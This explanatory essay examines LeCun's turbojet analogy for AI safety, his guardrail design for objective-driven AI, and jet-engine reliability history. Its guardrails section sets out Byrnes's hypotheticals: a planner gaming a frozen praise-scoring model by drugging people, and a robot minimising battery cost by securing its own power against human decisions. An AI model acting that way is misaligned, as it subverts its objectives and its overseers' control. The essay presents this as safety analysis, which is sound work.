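# Reliability versus safety in the turbojet analogy for controllable AI

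## The turbojet argument and its terms

The turbojet argument is an analogy between jet engines and artificial intelligence (AI). A turbojet is a jet engine that compresses incoming air, burns fuel in it and pushes an aircraft forward with the exhaust. The computer scientist Yann LeCun argues that engineers will make advanced AI safe the same way they made turbojets dependable, through iterative engineering. For decades, they tested engine designs, put them to use, investigated their failures and corrected them.

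LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for their work on deep learning, the technique behind current AI. He was Meta's chief AI scientist for years and now chairs AMI Labs, which he founded. Hinton and Bengio have since warned that advanced AI could be catastrophic. LeCun thinks this fear is misplaced, and he often uses an analogy with turbojets to explain why.

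The main objection comes from system safety, the branch of engineering that studies accidents in large systems such as aircraft and power plants. Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer and the field's best-known theorist, holds that reliability is a property of a component, while safety is a property of the whole system of machines, people and rules in which the component works. The dispute is over what made flying safe, and therefore what AI developers would have to copy.

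### LeCun's statements, 2023 to 2026

LeCun was already using the comparison in Twitter posts in the spring of 2023, some of which *Transcript and Brief Response to Twitter Conversation* collects. He wrote that worrying about the alignment of superhuman AI (whether its goals match those of people) was like worrying about turbojet safety in 1920. He argued that engineers would refine AI step by step, as they had cars and aeroplanes, and that getting it slightly wrong might hurt some people but would not wipe out humanity. The same post ends with a different worst case, in which nobody finds a way to make such machines safe and "we won't deploy them". These two claims do not fit together well, because if people get hurt along the way, somebody has deployed a machine that was not yet safe.

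The analogy reached a wide audience that June, when the BBC reported remarks LeCun had made at a press event in Paris, which TechSpot then relayed. He said that asking how to make human-level AI safe was like asking someone in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe, since human-level AI, like the turbojet in 1930, had not yet been invented. "Turbojets were eventually made incredibly reliable and safe," he said. He added that the data centre housing the AI would have an off switch and that developers would not go ahead with a design they found unsafe. Taylor (2023) also recorded both reassurances in *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*.

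In another Twitter post, LeCun wrote that one does not just "solve" the alignment problem, any more than one solves the safety problem for turbojets, cars, rockets or human societies. He wrote that "engineering-for-reliability" is always a process of continuous refinement. He starts with a safety problem but offers a method for achieving reliability.

Later in 2023, in TIME's interview *Yann LeCun*, he extended the analogy from the engine to the whole aircraft. He said that people who expect a superintelligent system (one that outperforms humans in nearly every domain) to escape control the moment someone turns it on are imagining an absurd procedure. It is as if the builders of the first transatlantic jet had skipped all testing, put a thousand people on board and hoped that it would not blow up. Airliners, he said, became very safe through decades of fine tuning, and although anyone can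 imagine hundreds of ways for a turbojet to fail, designing a reliable one takes real expertise. The magazine's editors inserted a note in this answer saying that thousands of passengers had died in the trial and error behind today's aviation safety. LeCun also conceded that engineers had not begun to solve the problem for AI, because they had no good design for a superintelligent system to work on.

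That October he used the analogy to argue against regulation. He told the Financial Times, in an interview reprinted by Today in the Markets, that regulating the most advanced AI models now would be like regulating the jet airline industry in 1925. He said debate about existential risk (the risk that AI destroys humanity) was premature until someone had a design that could rival even a cat at learning. He objected specifically to regulating "research and development in AI", a phrase that PYMNTS's *Meta Science Chief Says AI Still Has Much to Learn* quotes from the same interview.

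Yann LeCun's fullest statement of the argument is in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, from March 2024. He said that no single fix or mathematical proof would make AI safe. Engineers would build in guardrails, or limits on what the machine may do, and correct them when some proved wrong and the machine did something unexpected. He said that a modern turbojet runs at very high temperatures, sometimes for 20 hours at a stretch, and that two of them can carry an airliner halfway around the world. According to LeCun, no general principle of turbojet safety produced this, and engine makers such as General Electric and Snecma have no separate group for safety, because "a better turbojet is also a safer turbojet". He concluded that AI developers likewise need to make better systems rather than specific provisions for safety.

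In a July 2025 conversation with the journalist Nicholas Thompson, transcribed in dig.watch's *Steering the future of AI* (2025), LeCun said the chance that some AI system will do something dangerous to at least some humans is about the same as the chance that your next jetliner will blow up. He was making a forecast about machines of his own proposed design. The comparison is loose because it sets the risk of a single flight beside the chance that some AI system, somewhere, harms somebody. At a risk of one in ten million per use, a billion uses would still lead to about a hundred harmful events.

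LeCun compared AI to jets again in Seoul on 12 October 2026, at the Global AI Leaders Seoul Dialogue (Nam, 2026, *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model*). The leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI had by then called for slower development. According to *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026), LeCun replied that developing AI is safer than building jets if proper safety standards are in place. He said that AI advances gradually and in many fields, so no machine with superhuman powers could suddenly appear and rule over people.

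### The argument in steps

LeCun's argument is about objective-driven AI, the design he proposes, rather than today's chatbots. He told Fridman that large language models (LLMs), the systems behind ChatGPT and its rivals, are not controllable, and he expects a different kind of machine to replace them on the way to human-level intelligence. Objective-driven AI plans its actions with a world model, which *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026) describes as the part that predicts the next state of the world from its present state and an imagined action. The machine searches for the sequence of actions that meets its set objective at the lowest cost. Its guardrails are further costs or constraints that penalise or rule out any plan it predicts will cause harm.

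LeCun has made the argument in interviews and posts, a piece at a time. Put together, the pieces come to roughly this:

1. Human-level AI does not exist yet, and nobody has a working design for it.
2. It will arrive by degrees, through machines about as capable as a rat or a cat, and so engineers will have time to learn.
3. These machines will pursue objectives that people give them, within guardrails that people build in.
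4. Some guardrails will be wrong. The failures will do limited harm, and engineers will find the faults and correct them.
5. If engineers cannot make a machine safe, nobody will build it or deploy it.
6. Engineers made turbojets reliable and safe by this kind of gradual correction, with no general theory of turbojet safety.
7. Therefore iterative engineering will make human-level AI reliable and safe too.

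The second and fourth premises depend on each other, because people can learn from a failure only if it leaves them able to do so. In the 2023 exchanges, LeCun's opponents mostly attacked this part of his argument. They thought that people might not get a second attempt with a superintelligent machine.

The fifth premise, about institutions, is that somebody will notice the danger in time and have both the power and the will to stop, possibly against their employer's interests. One commenter on the *Transcript and Brief Response to Twitter Conversation* distinguished the claim that there is no threat from the claim that "we will be able to see the threat and we will stop". The commenter thought the real disagreement was over how much warning people will get and how reliably a company like Meta would act on it. LeCun's remark about the off switch leaves a similar question open, since a switch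 protects people only if someone at the data centre knows when to use it.

Leveson's objection bears mainly on the sixth premise, which contains the phrase "reliable and safe", also used in Paris. LeCun treats reliability and safety as the same achievement. If they are different, the history of the turbojet may be much better evidence for reliability than for safety.

### A claim about method and a claim about timing

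LeCun puts the analogy to two uses, and a reader can accept one while rejecting the other.

The claim about method is that iteration makes machines safe. This was his answer to people who wanted alignment solved in advance, and it is the main argument of the Fridman interview. Much of it is ordinary engineering sense. Nobody derived a dependable jet engine from first principles, and it would be odd to demand a proof of safety for AI when no one has ever supplied one for a car.

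The claim about timing is that rules are premature before a working design exists. He used the example of 1925 to make this claim in the Financial Times. It does not follow from the claim about method. Someone could think that machines become safe only through trial and correction and still want rules from the start, such as a requirement that companies report their failures so that everyone can learn from them.

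The timing claim also stops applying once the design exists, and it is hard to say when that will be. In 2023, LeCun's test was a machine that could learn as well as a cat. According to a Chinese report, 金融界's *图灵奖得主杨立昆* (2026), he acknowledged in Seoul three years later that AI can prove mathematical theorems and pass professional examinations, but said robots still cannot do many household chores that a ten-year-old manages without training. By that standard, the AI equivalent of the turbojet has not been invented. But companies already deploy LLM-based agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own), and the comparison with 1925 does not work for these because their failures can already affect people.

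### A narrow and a wide reading

LeCun's statements also leave open how much has to improve besides the machine itself.

On a narrow reading of the turbojet argument, safe use follows once engineers perfect the machine. The clearest support for this reading is LeCun's remark to Fridman that AI needs no specific safety provisions, only better systems. His remarks to TIME also fit it. He said that developers would hard-wire the objectives, and that the machine would then be unable to produce an output that broke its guardrails. In 2025 he called this "safe by construction". The construction would only ensure that the machine stays within whatever guardrails it has, and LeCun immediately added that choosing the right ones is "not a solved problem".

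On a wide reading of the turbojet argument, the machine improves together with the testing, regulation and daily operations around it, as aircraft did. LeCun came closest to this reading when Thompson objected that aviation is one of the most regulated industries in the world and AI one of the least. LeCun denied that the two differ much. He said that a company that wants to sell AI for medical diagnosis or driver assistance must also test it carefully and get a government agency's authorisation, and that chatbots escape such rules because their risk of major harm is small. His condition in Seoul, that developers have proper safety standards in place, also fits the wide reading. So does his view, reported by Forlini (2026) in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that poor human oversight and system design caused that year's incidents with AI agents.

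LeCun tends to use the narrow reading when he explains where safety comes from, and the wide one when somebody asks him about regulation or an accident. The wide reading is easier to defend, because nobody disputes that airliners are heavily regulated. But if regulators and operators helped to make jets safe, then the history of jets is partly a history of rules, which makes it awkward to cite against rules for AI. LeCun can reply that he opposes rules on research and accepts them on products. That reply is consistent, but it depends heavily on his judgement that the AI products now on sale can do little harm.

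### Reliability, safety and the terms between them

*Reliability* is the probability that a component works as specified for a given time under given conditions. A toaster that heats up on every press of the lever for five years is reliable.

*Safety* is freedom from losses that the people affected regard as unacceptable. A family may put up with broken cups and burnt toast and still call their kitchen safe, but not if a child is scalded there. Which losses count depends on the people who would suffer them, so a manufacturer cannot determine them from the specification.

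A *hazard* is a state of the system that leads to a loss when the surrounding conditions are at their worst. A garden gate left open onto a busy road is a hazard. On most afternoons it causes no harm, but a toddler playing outside could walk through it and be hit by a passing lorry.

An *emergent property* belongs to a whole and arises from the way its parts interact, so inspecting the parts one at a time will not reveal it. For example, checking each car in a traffic jam for mechanical faults would not explain the jam, because every car may be working perfectly.

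A *sociotechnical system* is a technology together with the people, organisations and rules that build, run, use and oversee it. A city bus service includes the buses, the drivers and their shifts, the mechanics, the passengers, the company that sets the timetable and the authority that licenses it. For AI, the system would include the developer, the regulator, the operator (the person or organisation that deploys the machine and sets its objectives) and the users who work with it.

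A toaster can be reliable without being safe. Under a low shelf and beside a curtain, it may start a fire because it heats up every time, while a broken one in the same spot would be harmless. The toaster meets its specification in full, and the hazard comes from its placement. LeCun's analogy moves from reliability to safety without showing that making a machine reliable makes its use safe, and whether AI developers can follow the jet engine's example depends on that missing step.

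## How guardrails are meant to control an objective-driven AI

LeCun has described objective-driven AI in enough detail to work out what its guardrails could and could not prevent.

The fullest account is LeCun's *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), a position paper on how machines might learn and plan as efficiently as animals do. Its hard-wired "intrinsic cost" serves much of the purpose he later gave to guardrails. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022), a summary from four months earlier, lists damage to the machine and breaches of hard-coded behavioural constraints among the things this cost would penalise. LeCun's *Objective-Driven AI* (2024), the slides for a Harvard lecture, divides the objective into a task objective, which measures how far the machine is from its goal, and a guardrail objective, which consists of "immutable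 objective terms that ensure safety".

### How the machine chooses an action

Take a warehouse robot that has to carry a box to a loading bay. In LeCun's design, it would choose its next move like this:

1. The perception module turns camera images and other sensor readings into an estimate of the present state, such as where the shelves, the people and the robot itself are.
2. The actor, the module that does the planning, proposes a sequence of actions.
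3. The world model predicts the state that would follow each action.
4. The cost module scores the predicted states, with higher scores for worse ones.
5. The actor changes the sequence to bring the score down, and repeats the prediction and scoring until it settles on a cheap plan.
6. The robot carries out the first action, or the first few, and starts again from what its sensors now show.

A short-term memory stores the states and their costs, and a module called the configurator sets up all the other modules for the current task.

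Control engineers call this procedure model-predictive control and, as LeCun acknowledges, have used predictive models in this way since the 1950s. His machine, however, would learn its world model from data, along with part of its cost function. The learned part of the cost function is the critic, a module that estimates future costs so that the planner does not have to simulate everything.

The main safety advantage of LeCun's machine over an LLM is that it would test each plan against its guardrails before acting, even in a situation its training never covered. Developers train an LLM to behave well and hope that the training carries over to new requests. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) reports his complaint that almost none of today's AI agents can predict the outcome of their actions, which he called a very bad and possibly dangerous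 way to act.

The planner's task can be written as a formula. Suppose it looks n steps ahead from the present state s₀ and considers the actions a₀, a₁, …, aₙ₋₁. The world model predicts each state from the one before it, so that sₜ₊₁ = Pred(sₜ, aₜ). The planner searches for the actions that minimise

total cost = C(sₙ) + Σₜ Σᵢ wᵢ Gᵢ(sₜ)

Here C(sₙ) is the task cost, which measures how far the final predicted state is from the goal. Each Gᵢ is a guardrail cost, which is zero when a state respects the guardrail and grows with the size of the violation, and wᵢ is that guardrail's weight. The 2022 paper also combines its costs in a weighted sum. The double sum covers every guardrail at every predicted state, because LeCun's slides apply the guardrails to the whole predicted trajectory. A plan that drives a robot through a crowd is therefore penalized even if the robot stops somewhere safe.

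### Penalties and hard constraints

Suppose the robot has two routes to the loading bay. Plan A is a shortcut through an aisle where someone is picking stock, with a task cost of 1 and a guardrail violation of 2. Plan B goes round the outside of the warehouse, with a task cost of 6 and no violation. If the guardrail's weight is w, the total cost is 1 + 2w for plan A and 6 for plan B, so the robot drives through the occupied aisle if w is below 2.5 and goes round the outside if w is higher.

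A penalty therefore doesn't rule out a harmful plan, because the planner will still choose it if the alternatives have higher costs. With a penalty weight of 3, plan A has a cost of 7 and the robot chooses plan B. But if a blocked corridor raises plan B's cost to 8, the robot chooses plan A and goes through the aisle.

Under a hard constraint, the planner considers only plans in which every predicted state has a guardrail cost of zero, so it rejects plan A no matter how long the detour is. The drawback is that sometimes no plan qualifies. If people are standing in every aisle, the robot has to stop where it is, so its engineers need to have made sure that stopping there is safe.

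The simplest strategy, according to *BC-MPPI* (2025), a paper on planners that sample many possible trajectories, is to add a soft penalty for unsafe behaviour to the objective. Another common approach, set out in *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (2025), is to have the machine maximise its reward while keeping its expected cumulative safety cost within a threshold. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, points out that such a limit cannot certify any individual action, because it applies only to an average. Suppose a short cut takes a robot through an occupied aisle on about one trip in twenty, and each violation has a safety cost of 2. The expected cost per trip is 0.1, so a threshold of 0.1 would allow the short cut.

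LeCun's descriptions of guardrails fit both penalties and constraints. His slides have the machine minimise task and guardrail objectives together, which suggests penalties. In the 2025 conversation with Thompson, he said the machine would accomplish its objective "subject to the guardrails", which is how mathematicians introduce a constraint. In a post reproduced in *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom* (2026), he also calls guardrails constraints and insists that the machine "must" abide by them. Only hard constraints would justify that word, because a planner will accept any penalty if the alternative scores worse.

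The 2022 paper leaves another gap. LeCun makes the intrinsic cost immutable, so neither learning nor outside interference can change it, but he lets the configurator adjust the weights of the intrinsic cost's parts to suit the task. In the warehouse, lowering the guardrail's weight from 3 to 2 would send the robot through the occupied aisle, even though the guardrail itself stayed the same. Engineers could close this gap by fixing the guardrail weights, but someone would still have to decide what they should be.

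### What "by construction" guarantees

Now suppose the person in the aisle is crouching behind a pallet, and the world model predicts that the aisle will be empty. The predicted violation for plan A falls from 2 to 0, so its total cost is 1 at any weight. A hard constraint would also allow the plan, because the planner can apply the constraint only to predicted states.

| Predicted violation for plan A | Rule | Cost of plan A | Cost of plan B | Robot's choice |
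|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (correct) | Weight of 1 | 3 | 6 | A |
| 2 (correct) | Weight of 3 | 7 | 6 | B |
| 2 (correct) | Hard constraint | Ruled out | 6 | B |
| 0 (wrong) | Weight of 1,000 | 1 | 6 | A |
| 0 (wrong) | Hard constraint | 1 | 6 | A |

A smaller error can also keep the robot on plan A. The robot switches to plan B only when the weight exceeds 5/v, where v is the violation the world model predicts for plan A. That threshold is 2.5 if the model correctly predicts a violation of 2, but 50 if it predicts 0.1.

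Hard constraints guarantee that the machine will not carry out a plan that it predicts will break a written rule. This guarantee is useful, and LLMs offer nothing like it. But the machine would be "safe by construction" only if its predictions were correct and its rules covered the harms it could cause.

In LeCun's slides, the world model can produce a range of plausible futures, and the machine can plan for the average case or the worst case. If the world model assigns a one-in-twenty chance to someone being behind the pallet, average-case planning uses an expected violation of 0.1 and needs a weight above 50 to keep the robot out of the aisle. Worst-case planning uses the full violation of 2, so a weight above 2.5 is enough. But somebody might step out from behind any shelf, so worst-case planning could close most of the warehouse to the robot. Neither method helps if the world model assigns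 zero probability to the person being there.

In his 2026 conversation with Manyika, LeCun said that future AI should also be able to predict how reliable its own predictions are. When a prediction is uncertain, he said, the machine should take the action, observe the result and correct its model. He was talking about curiosity, and gave the example of babies who throw their toys from a highchair to watch them fall. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of the field, gives nearly the opposite advice for a robot working near people: it should make smaller movements, plan less far ahead, look again, or hand control to a fallback.

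The guarantee also does not hold when the machine acts without planning. Because planning is slow, the 2022 paper includes a faster mode in which a trained policy chooses an action directly from the perceived state, without using the world model or the cost module. The machine learns this policy by imitating its earlier plans, so the guardrails affect the policy only through its training. LeCun calls in his slides for AI that is safe "by design, not by fine-tuning", but in this mode his machine would depend on training for safety much as an LLM does.

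### Planning with JEPA world models

The reliability of the guarantee depends on how well the machine predicts. LeCun's preferred type of world model, the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA), uses an encoder to turn video into a compact, abstract representation. A predictor then forecasts the next representation rather than every pixel of the next frame. The encoder can drop details that are hard to predict and do not matter, such as the position of each leaf on a roadside tree.

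Meta's main demonstration was V-JEPA 2, from June 2025. According to its abstract, which *AMI not AGI?* reprints, the researchers trained the model on more than a million hours of internet video. They then used less than 62 hours of robot video to train V-JEPA 2-AC, a version that predicts the results of actions, and ran it on robot arms in two laboratories where they had collected no training data. Given an image of the goal, the arms could pick up and place objects without any training on that task.

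*From Generation to Simulation* (2026) puts the planning time for V-JEPA 2-AC at about 16 seconds per action, compared with about four minutes for a planner that generates pixels. A person walks about 20 metres in 16 seconds, so a warehouse robot that planned at this speed could not keep up with the people around it. Its engineers would be tempted to rely on the faster mode that skips the guardrails.

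Progress since then has been uneven. *Value-guided action planning with JEPA world models* (2026) describes the planning performance of earlier JEPA models as "promising yet still limited". *Progress-JEPA* (2026) points out that training optimises predictions over a short horizon, whereas a planner needs to rank whole sequences of future states by how much closer they come to the goal. *Stuck in Place* (2026) tries to diagnose and fix stalling in JEPA planners.

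Errors also accumulate over a plan. If a position error of two centimetres grew by 10% at every step, it would exceed two metres after 50 steps. Frequent replanning helps because each new observation corrects the starting point, but the planner still has to compare long sequences of actions before it moves. *JEPA-Anything* (2026) notes that a small error can grow until the planner ranks a poor sequence above a better one. The paper compares a modified JEPA with a standard one of the same size on three simulated bodies that have to move around. Over five training runs, the modified version did better on average with two of the bodies and worse with the third. *A Generalization Theory for JEPA-Based World Models* (2026) is more encouraging for LeCun. It finds that predicting representations and predicting raw observations work about equally well on short, easy tasks, and argues that the advantage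 of predicting representations grows as plans get longer and errors build up.

These experiments mostly test whether a machine reaches its goal, so they concern the task cost. The closest published work to a test of LeCun's guardrails is *JEPA-Shield* (November 2026). People write safety rules in physical terms, such as the distance in metres between a robot and a shelf, but a JEPA's abstract representation may not make such quantities available, a difficulty the cost formula doesn't show. *JEPA-Shield* therefore freezes a trained JEPA and adds two components, one that converts its predictions into movements through physical space and one that estimates which areas are unsafe. Before accepting a plan, the system checks it against the physical constraints, with an allowance for prediction error.

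The allowance comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method that measures the errors on a set of trial cases and adds a margin wide enough to cover most of them. The margin is trustworthy as long as the conditions of use resemble the trials. Freezing the JEPA probably helps as well, because a world model's representations can shift if it keeps learning, and an unchanged guardrail may then measure something else.

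Related work covers other learned world models. *Pixels to Proofs* (2026) compares its method of safe control with a shield that can override the planner's action and a method that only steers the planner towards states that resemble known safe ones. *Towards Safe World Models* counts SafeDreamer, which builds a safety limit into a different family of world models, as direct evidence that world models can support constrained decisions. The survey adds that such results depend on the learned costs, the accuracy of the model and how well the benchmark's constraints match physical hazards. This work is useful for keeping a robot from hitting things, but a collision is much easier to define than most of the harms people fear from advanced AI. Nobody appears to have tested a JEPA with a guardrail such as "obey humans".

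### How a planner finds its model's errors

Prediction errors matter more than they would if they were spread evenly over good and bad plans, because the planner searches for plans that score well on its objectives. A harmful plan scores well when the world model fails to predict the harm.

Suppose there are 1,000 possible short cuts, all dangerous, and the world model has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of missing the danger in each. The chance that at least one looks safe is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. With 10,000 short cuts, it is above 99.99%. If such a short cut scores better on the objective than the safe detour, a thorough planner will find and choose it. Improving the planner can therefore make the machine more dangerous unless the world model also improves, which complicates LeCun's claim that better AI will be safer.

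The same thing can happen with errors in the cost module. Steven Byrnes, who researches how to give AI safe motivations, makes this a central argument of *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. He considers LeCun's suggestion that the intrinsic cost could include social drives, such as finding people's company and praise rewarding. He imagines that engineers ask people to rate video frames for how much joy or praise they show, train a scoring model on the ratings and then freeze it. A powerful machine could get an excellent score by strapping people into beds and drugging them until they praised it. It could also make films with strange textures that the scoring model happened to rate highly. The critic has a similar weakness, since it has to estimate the cost of plans unlike anything in its past experience.

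Byrnes admits that he is guessing how LeCun would build these drives, and LeCun might have something better in mind. The danger also depends on how much the machine can do. A warehouse robot can only drive and lift, so its engineers can test a fair share of its possible plans. Byrnes is thinking of machines that can invent new technology, whose plans could be very different from anything their engineers had tested.

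Byrnes also argues that ordinary costs can lead an AI to try to escape human control. LeCun lists hunger among the possible intrinsic costs, which for a robot would mean a low battery. If the world model predicts that people may decide not to recharge the robot, plans that secure its own power supply will score better than plans that leave the decision to them. LeCun told Fridman that machines will not try to dominate people, because the desire to dominate "has to be hardwired". On Byrnes's account, a planner without that desire can arrive at the same behaviour while minimising some other cost. A guardrail could rule out such plans, but somebody would first have to think of them and work out how to recognise them in a predicted state.

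Byrnes thinks the design might lead to controllable AI if someone works out what to put in the intrinsic cost, and LeCun agrees that this kind of problem is still open. They disagree largely about the order of work. LeCun expects engineers to improve the guardrails as they build more capable machines, while Byrnes thinks a research programme of this kind should stop its other work until it has an answer.

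### What the guardrails leave out

Even a machine with perfect predictions would be constrained only by the rules someone had written. A guardrail against touching people would not stop a robot from leaving a pallet in front of a fire exit. In the podcast with Fridman, LeCun gave two examples of guardrails: obey humans, and do not obey them if it is "hurting other humans", within limits. Both rules are hard to write as cost functions. Engineers would need a measure of hurt that the machine could calculate from a predicted state, and they would have to decide how much hurt falls "within limits".

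LeCun answers worries about incomplete guardrails by comparing guardrails to laws, according to a critic's paraphrase in *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI safety*, a post about a talk he gave at MIT. The comparison has some force, because most people live fairly safely under laws even though no legal code anticipates every harm, and legislators amend the law when they discover abuses. LeCun expects engineers to correct guardrails in the same way.

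But laws rely on police and courts to enforce them, on judges to apply them to cases that no legislator imagined, and on most people to avoid many harmful acts that are legal. LeCun's planner would have no such restraint, because an act that no guardrail covers carries no penalty. His guardrails would be stronger than laws in one respect. People can knowingly break a law, while a machine with hard constraints would reject any plan that it predicted would violate them. This strictness makes gaps in the rules more important.

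In *Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence*, Ivan Vendrov expects that if the first AI to transform the world had this architecture, safety work would look like the work that now goes into self-driving cars. Engineers can understand and debug each component of such a car separately without much difficulty. It is harder to manage how the components interact with one another and with a huge variety of surroundings, which takes heavy and continuing investment in testing and redundancy. Vendrov agrees with LeCun that the work will be iterative, but the comparison with cars implies that engineers would have to test the whole machine in the places where people use it, as well as improve its parts.

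## How jet engines became reliable

The Junkers Jumo 004, the first mass-produced turbojet, powered the German Me 262 fighter in 1944 and ran for about 10 to 25 hours before it needed an overhaul. Germany was short of nickel and chromium, so Junkers made many of the hottest parts from ordinary steel with an aluminium coating. An engine on a modern airliner often runs for more than 20,000 hours before it is removed from the wing for maintenance. LeCun is right that engineers achieved this gradually, but they relied on regulators, airlines and accident investigators to find out what to fix.

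Airliners now use turbofans, which are turbojets with a large fan at the front that pushes some of the air around the engine's core. In high-bypass turbofans, the usual type today, most of the air goes around the core. LeCun calls all of these engines turbojets, but the difference does not affect his argument.

### In-flight shutdowns

A common measure of an engine's reliability is its in-flight shutdown rate, which is how often the engine stops in the air or the crew turns it off. Regulators use this rate to decide how far twin-engine aircraft may fly from an airport. US rules long kept most of these aircraft within 60 minutes of an airport, so that they would never have to fly on a single engine for more than an hour. In 1985, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began to allow longer routes over water under rules called ETOPS (extended operations). Engines on aircraft that fly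 further from an airport must have a lower shutdown rate across the world fleet.

| Flying time to an airport on one engine | Highest shutdown rate per 1,000 engine-hours | Equivalent to one shutdown every |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 120 minutes | 0.05 | 20,000 hours |
| Up to 180 minutes | 0.02 | 50,000 hours |
| Over 180 minutes | 0.01 | 100,000 hours |

The most dependable modern engines do far better than this, with only a few shutdowns per million hours.

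The limits make sense because the aircraft has a second engine. On a ten-hour flight, two engines run for 20 engine-hours, so at a rate of 0.02 shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours, one of them will shut down on about one flight in 2,500. The chance that the other then stops during a three-hour diversion is about 1 in 17,000. Multiplying these probabilities gives a double failure on about one flight in 42 million.

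That multiplication is valid only if the two failures are independent, and most double failures are not. The FAA's *Propulsion System and Auxiliary Power Unit (APU) Related Aircraft Safety Hazards* (1999) lists 103 occasions between 1982 and 1991 when an aircraft with high-bypass engines lost power in more than one engine. Only six had unrelated causes. Birds, ice, volcanic ash and other environmental hazards caused 44, and human errors such as faulty servicing caused another 19. Making each engine more reliable does little to prevent these events, because a flock of birds can stop two reliable engines at once.

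An engine shutdown need not endanger anyone. The FAA's *3rd Technical Report On Propulsion System and Auxiliary Power Unit (APU)* (2017) grades engine events by their consequences for the aircraft and the people in it. If one engine shuts down above 1,500 feet and the aircraft loses only that engine's thrust and services, the event is rated level 0, "no safety effect". The regulator therefore already tracks how often engines stop separately from how much harm results.

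### Certification tests

Before an engine enters service, its maker must put it through a series of tests. American requirements include a 150-hour endurance run, with long periods at take-off power.

In the bird test, engineers run the engine up to full power and fire dead birds into it from a cannon. After several smaller birds, the engine must still produce most of its thrust. After a single large one it may stop, as long as this doesn't endanger the aircraft. The testers use freshly killed birds because thawed ones lose moisture. John Downer, who studies technology and its regulation at the University of Bristol, describes in *The Aviation Paradox* (2017) how experts still dispute which species to use, how many to fire and how fast.

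The blade-release test checks what happens when a fan blade breaks. Engineers run the engine at full speed and detach a blade, usually with a small explosive charge. The casing has to contain the fragments, and the engine must not catch fire or tear loose from its mounts.

This test is meant to keep a broken blade away from the passengers. It does not measure how often blades break, so an engine that passes may be no more reliable than one that fails. The strong casing is extra weight on every flight where no blade breaks, and a lighter one would be better by most measures of engine performance. This is hard to reconcile with LeCun's remark that a better turbojet is also a safer one.

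According to the National Research Council's *Causes of Incidents and Accidents* (1998), makers design commercial engines to contain broken blades but not broken disks, the heavy rotating hubs that hold the blades. A casing that could stop a disk would be impractically heavy. Makers instead rely on strict manufacturing, repeated inspection, and a limit on how long each disk may stay in use. For disks, safety does depend on reliability, and also on airlines respecting that limit. One of the fatal accidents in the FAA's 1982–1991 data began when a fan disk broke apart after an airline had kept it in service beyond its permitted life.

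### Investigation and mandatory fixes

In 1989, a fan disk broke apart in the tail engine of United Airlines Flight 232, and the debris cut the hydraulic lines that powered the flight controls. The crew steered by varying the thrust of the two remaining engines and almost reached the runway at Sioux City, Iowa, before the aircraft crashed. Many of those on board survived.

Investigators traced the break to a flaw in the original metal, which had grown into a crack over the life of the disk. According to the National Research Council, the metal supplier, the forging company, the engine maker and the airline had all inspected the part. The official inquiry named the airline's inspection process as the probable cause, because the process took too little account of the limits of human inspectors. The Council's committee thought singling out one cause was a mistake. It wanted corrective action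 at several points in the chain, so that a flaw missed at one would not lead to another accident.

When a fault may exist in other aircraft, the FAA can issue an airworthiness directive, a legally binding order to inspect, repair or replace a part by a deadline. An airline that ignores the order may not fly the aircraft. After the Sioux City crash, the FAA ordered inspections of other disks of the same type.

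The regulator has thousands of faults to consider, so it also needs to know which ones are likely to hurt people. Since 1994 it has used the hazard ratio, the share of a given type of failure that has serious or severe consequences. Between 1982 and 1991, fragments of broken blades escaped from engines 195 times, with serious or severe consequences in 11 cases, or about 1 in 18. For disks the figure was 23 out of 69, or 1 in 3. If engineers expect a newly discovered flaw to break three disks before the next routine inspection, they should expect about one of those failures to be serious, which is a strong reason to ground aircraft early.

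The hazard ratios come from the Continued Airworthiness Assessment Methodologies (CAAM) committee, which engine and aircraft makers set up at the FAA's request. Its work concerned the danger from engines, not their performance. General Electric and Snecma, LeCun's examples of companies without a separate safety group, both took part. A General Electric representative co-chaired the committee for the FAA's third report, and Snecma had a member on it.

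### Uncontained failures since 1982

CAAM's figures for uncontained failures are good evidence of how much engines have improved. A failure is uncontained if a piece of a broken rotating part passes all the way through the engine's outer housing. It does not count as uncontained if the piece punctures the housing but stays inside, or if it flies out through the inlet or exhaust without going through any structure.

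CAAM then grades each event by what happened, not by what might have happened. Level 3, "serious", includes substantial damage to the aircraft, an uncontrolled fire or a rapid loss of cabin pressure. Level 4, "severe", includes a forced landing, the loss of the aircraft, and serious injury or death. Later reports added a level 5 for the worst events.

Between 1982 and 1991, the committee counted 283 uncontained failures, 38 of them serious or severe, in 199 million flights. From January 1992 to November 1996, it counted 99 failures, 8 of them serious or severe, in 127 million flights. The overall rate fell by about 45%, from 14.2 to 7.8 per ten million flights, and the rate of serious and severe failures fell by about two-thirds.

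The later reports cover a somewhat different fleet, with fewer small aircraft, so high-bypass engines give the fairest comparison over the whole period. The figures for 1992–2000 overlap with those for 1992–1996 because the FAA's *2nd Technical Report on Propulsion System and APU-Related Aircraft Safety Hazards* also starts in 1992.

| Period | Flights with high-bypass engines | Uncontained failures per 100 million flights | Serious or worse | Severe or worse |
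|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1982–1991 | 40 million | 343 | 33 | 8 |
| 1992–Nov 1996 | 50 million | 139 | 10 | 0 |
| 1992–2000 | 101 million | 129 | 10 | 1 |
| 2001–2012 | 314 million | 30 | 3 | 1 |

The rate of uncontained failures fell by more than 90% in about two decades. Measured by running time, these engines went from one uncontained failure every 1.7 million engine-hours to one every 13 million. The committee warns that its definitions and membership changed between reports, and that companies did not report every minor event. It is more confident that it captured the severe events, but only three occurred in the first period and three in the last, so exactly how much their rate improved is uncertain. The data also exclude several of the earliest jet engines, for which no reliable reports exist. They cover a period when the industry was refining a mature technology, about 30 years after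 the first jet airliner entered service.

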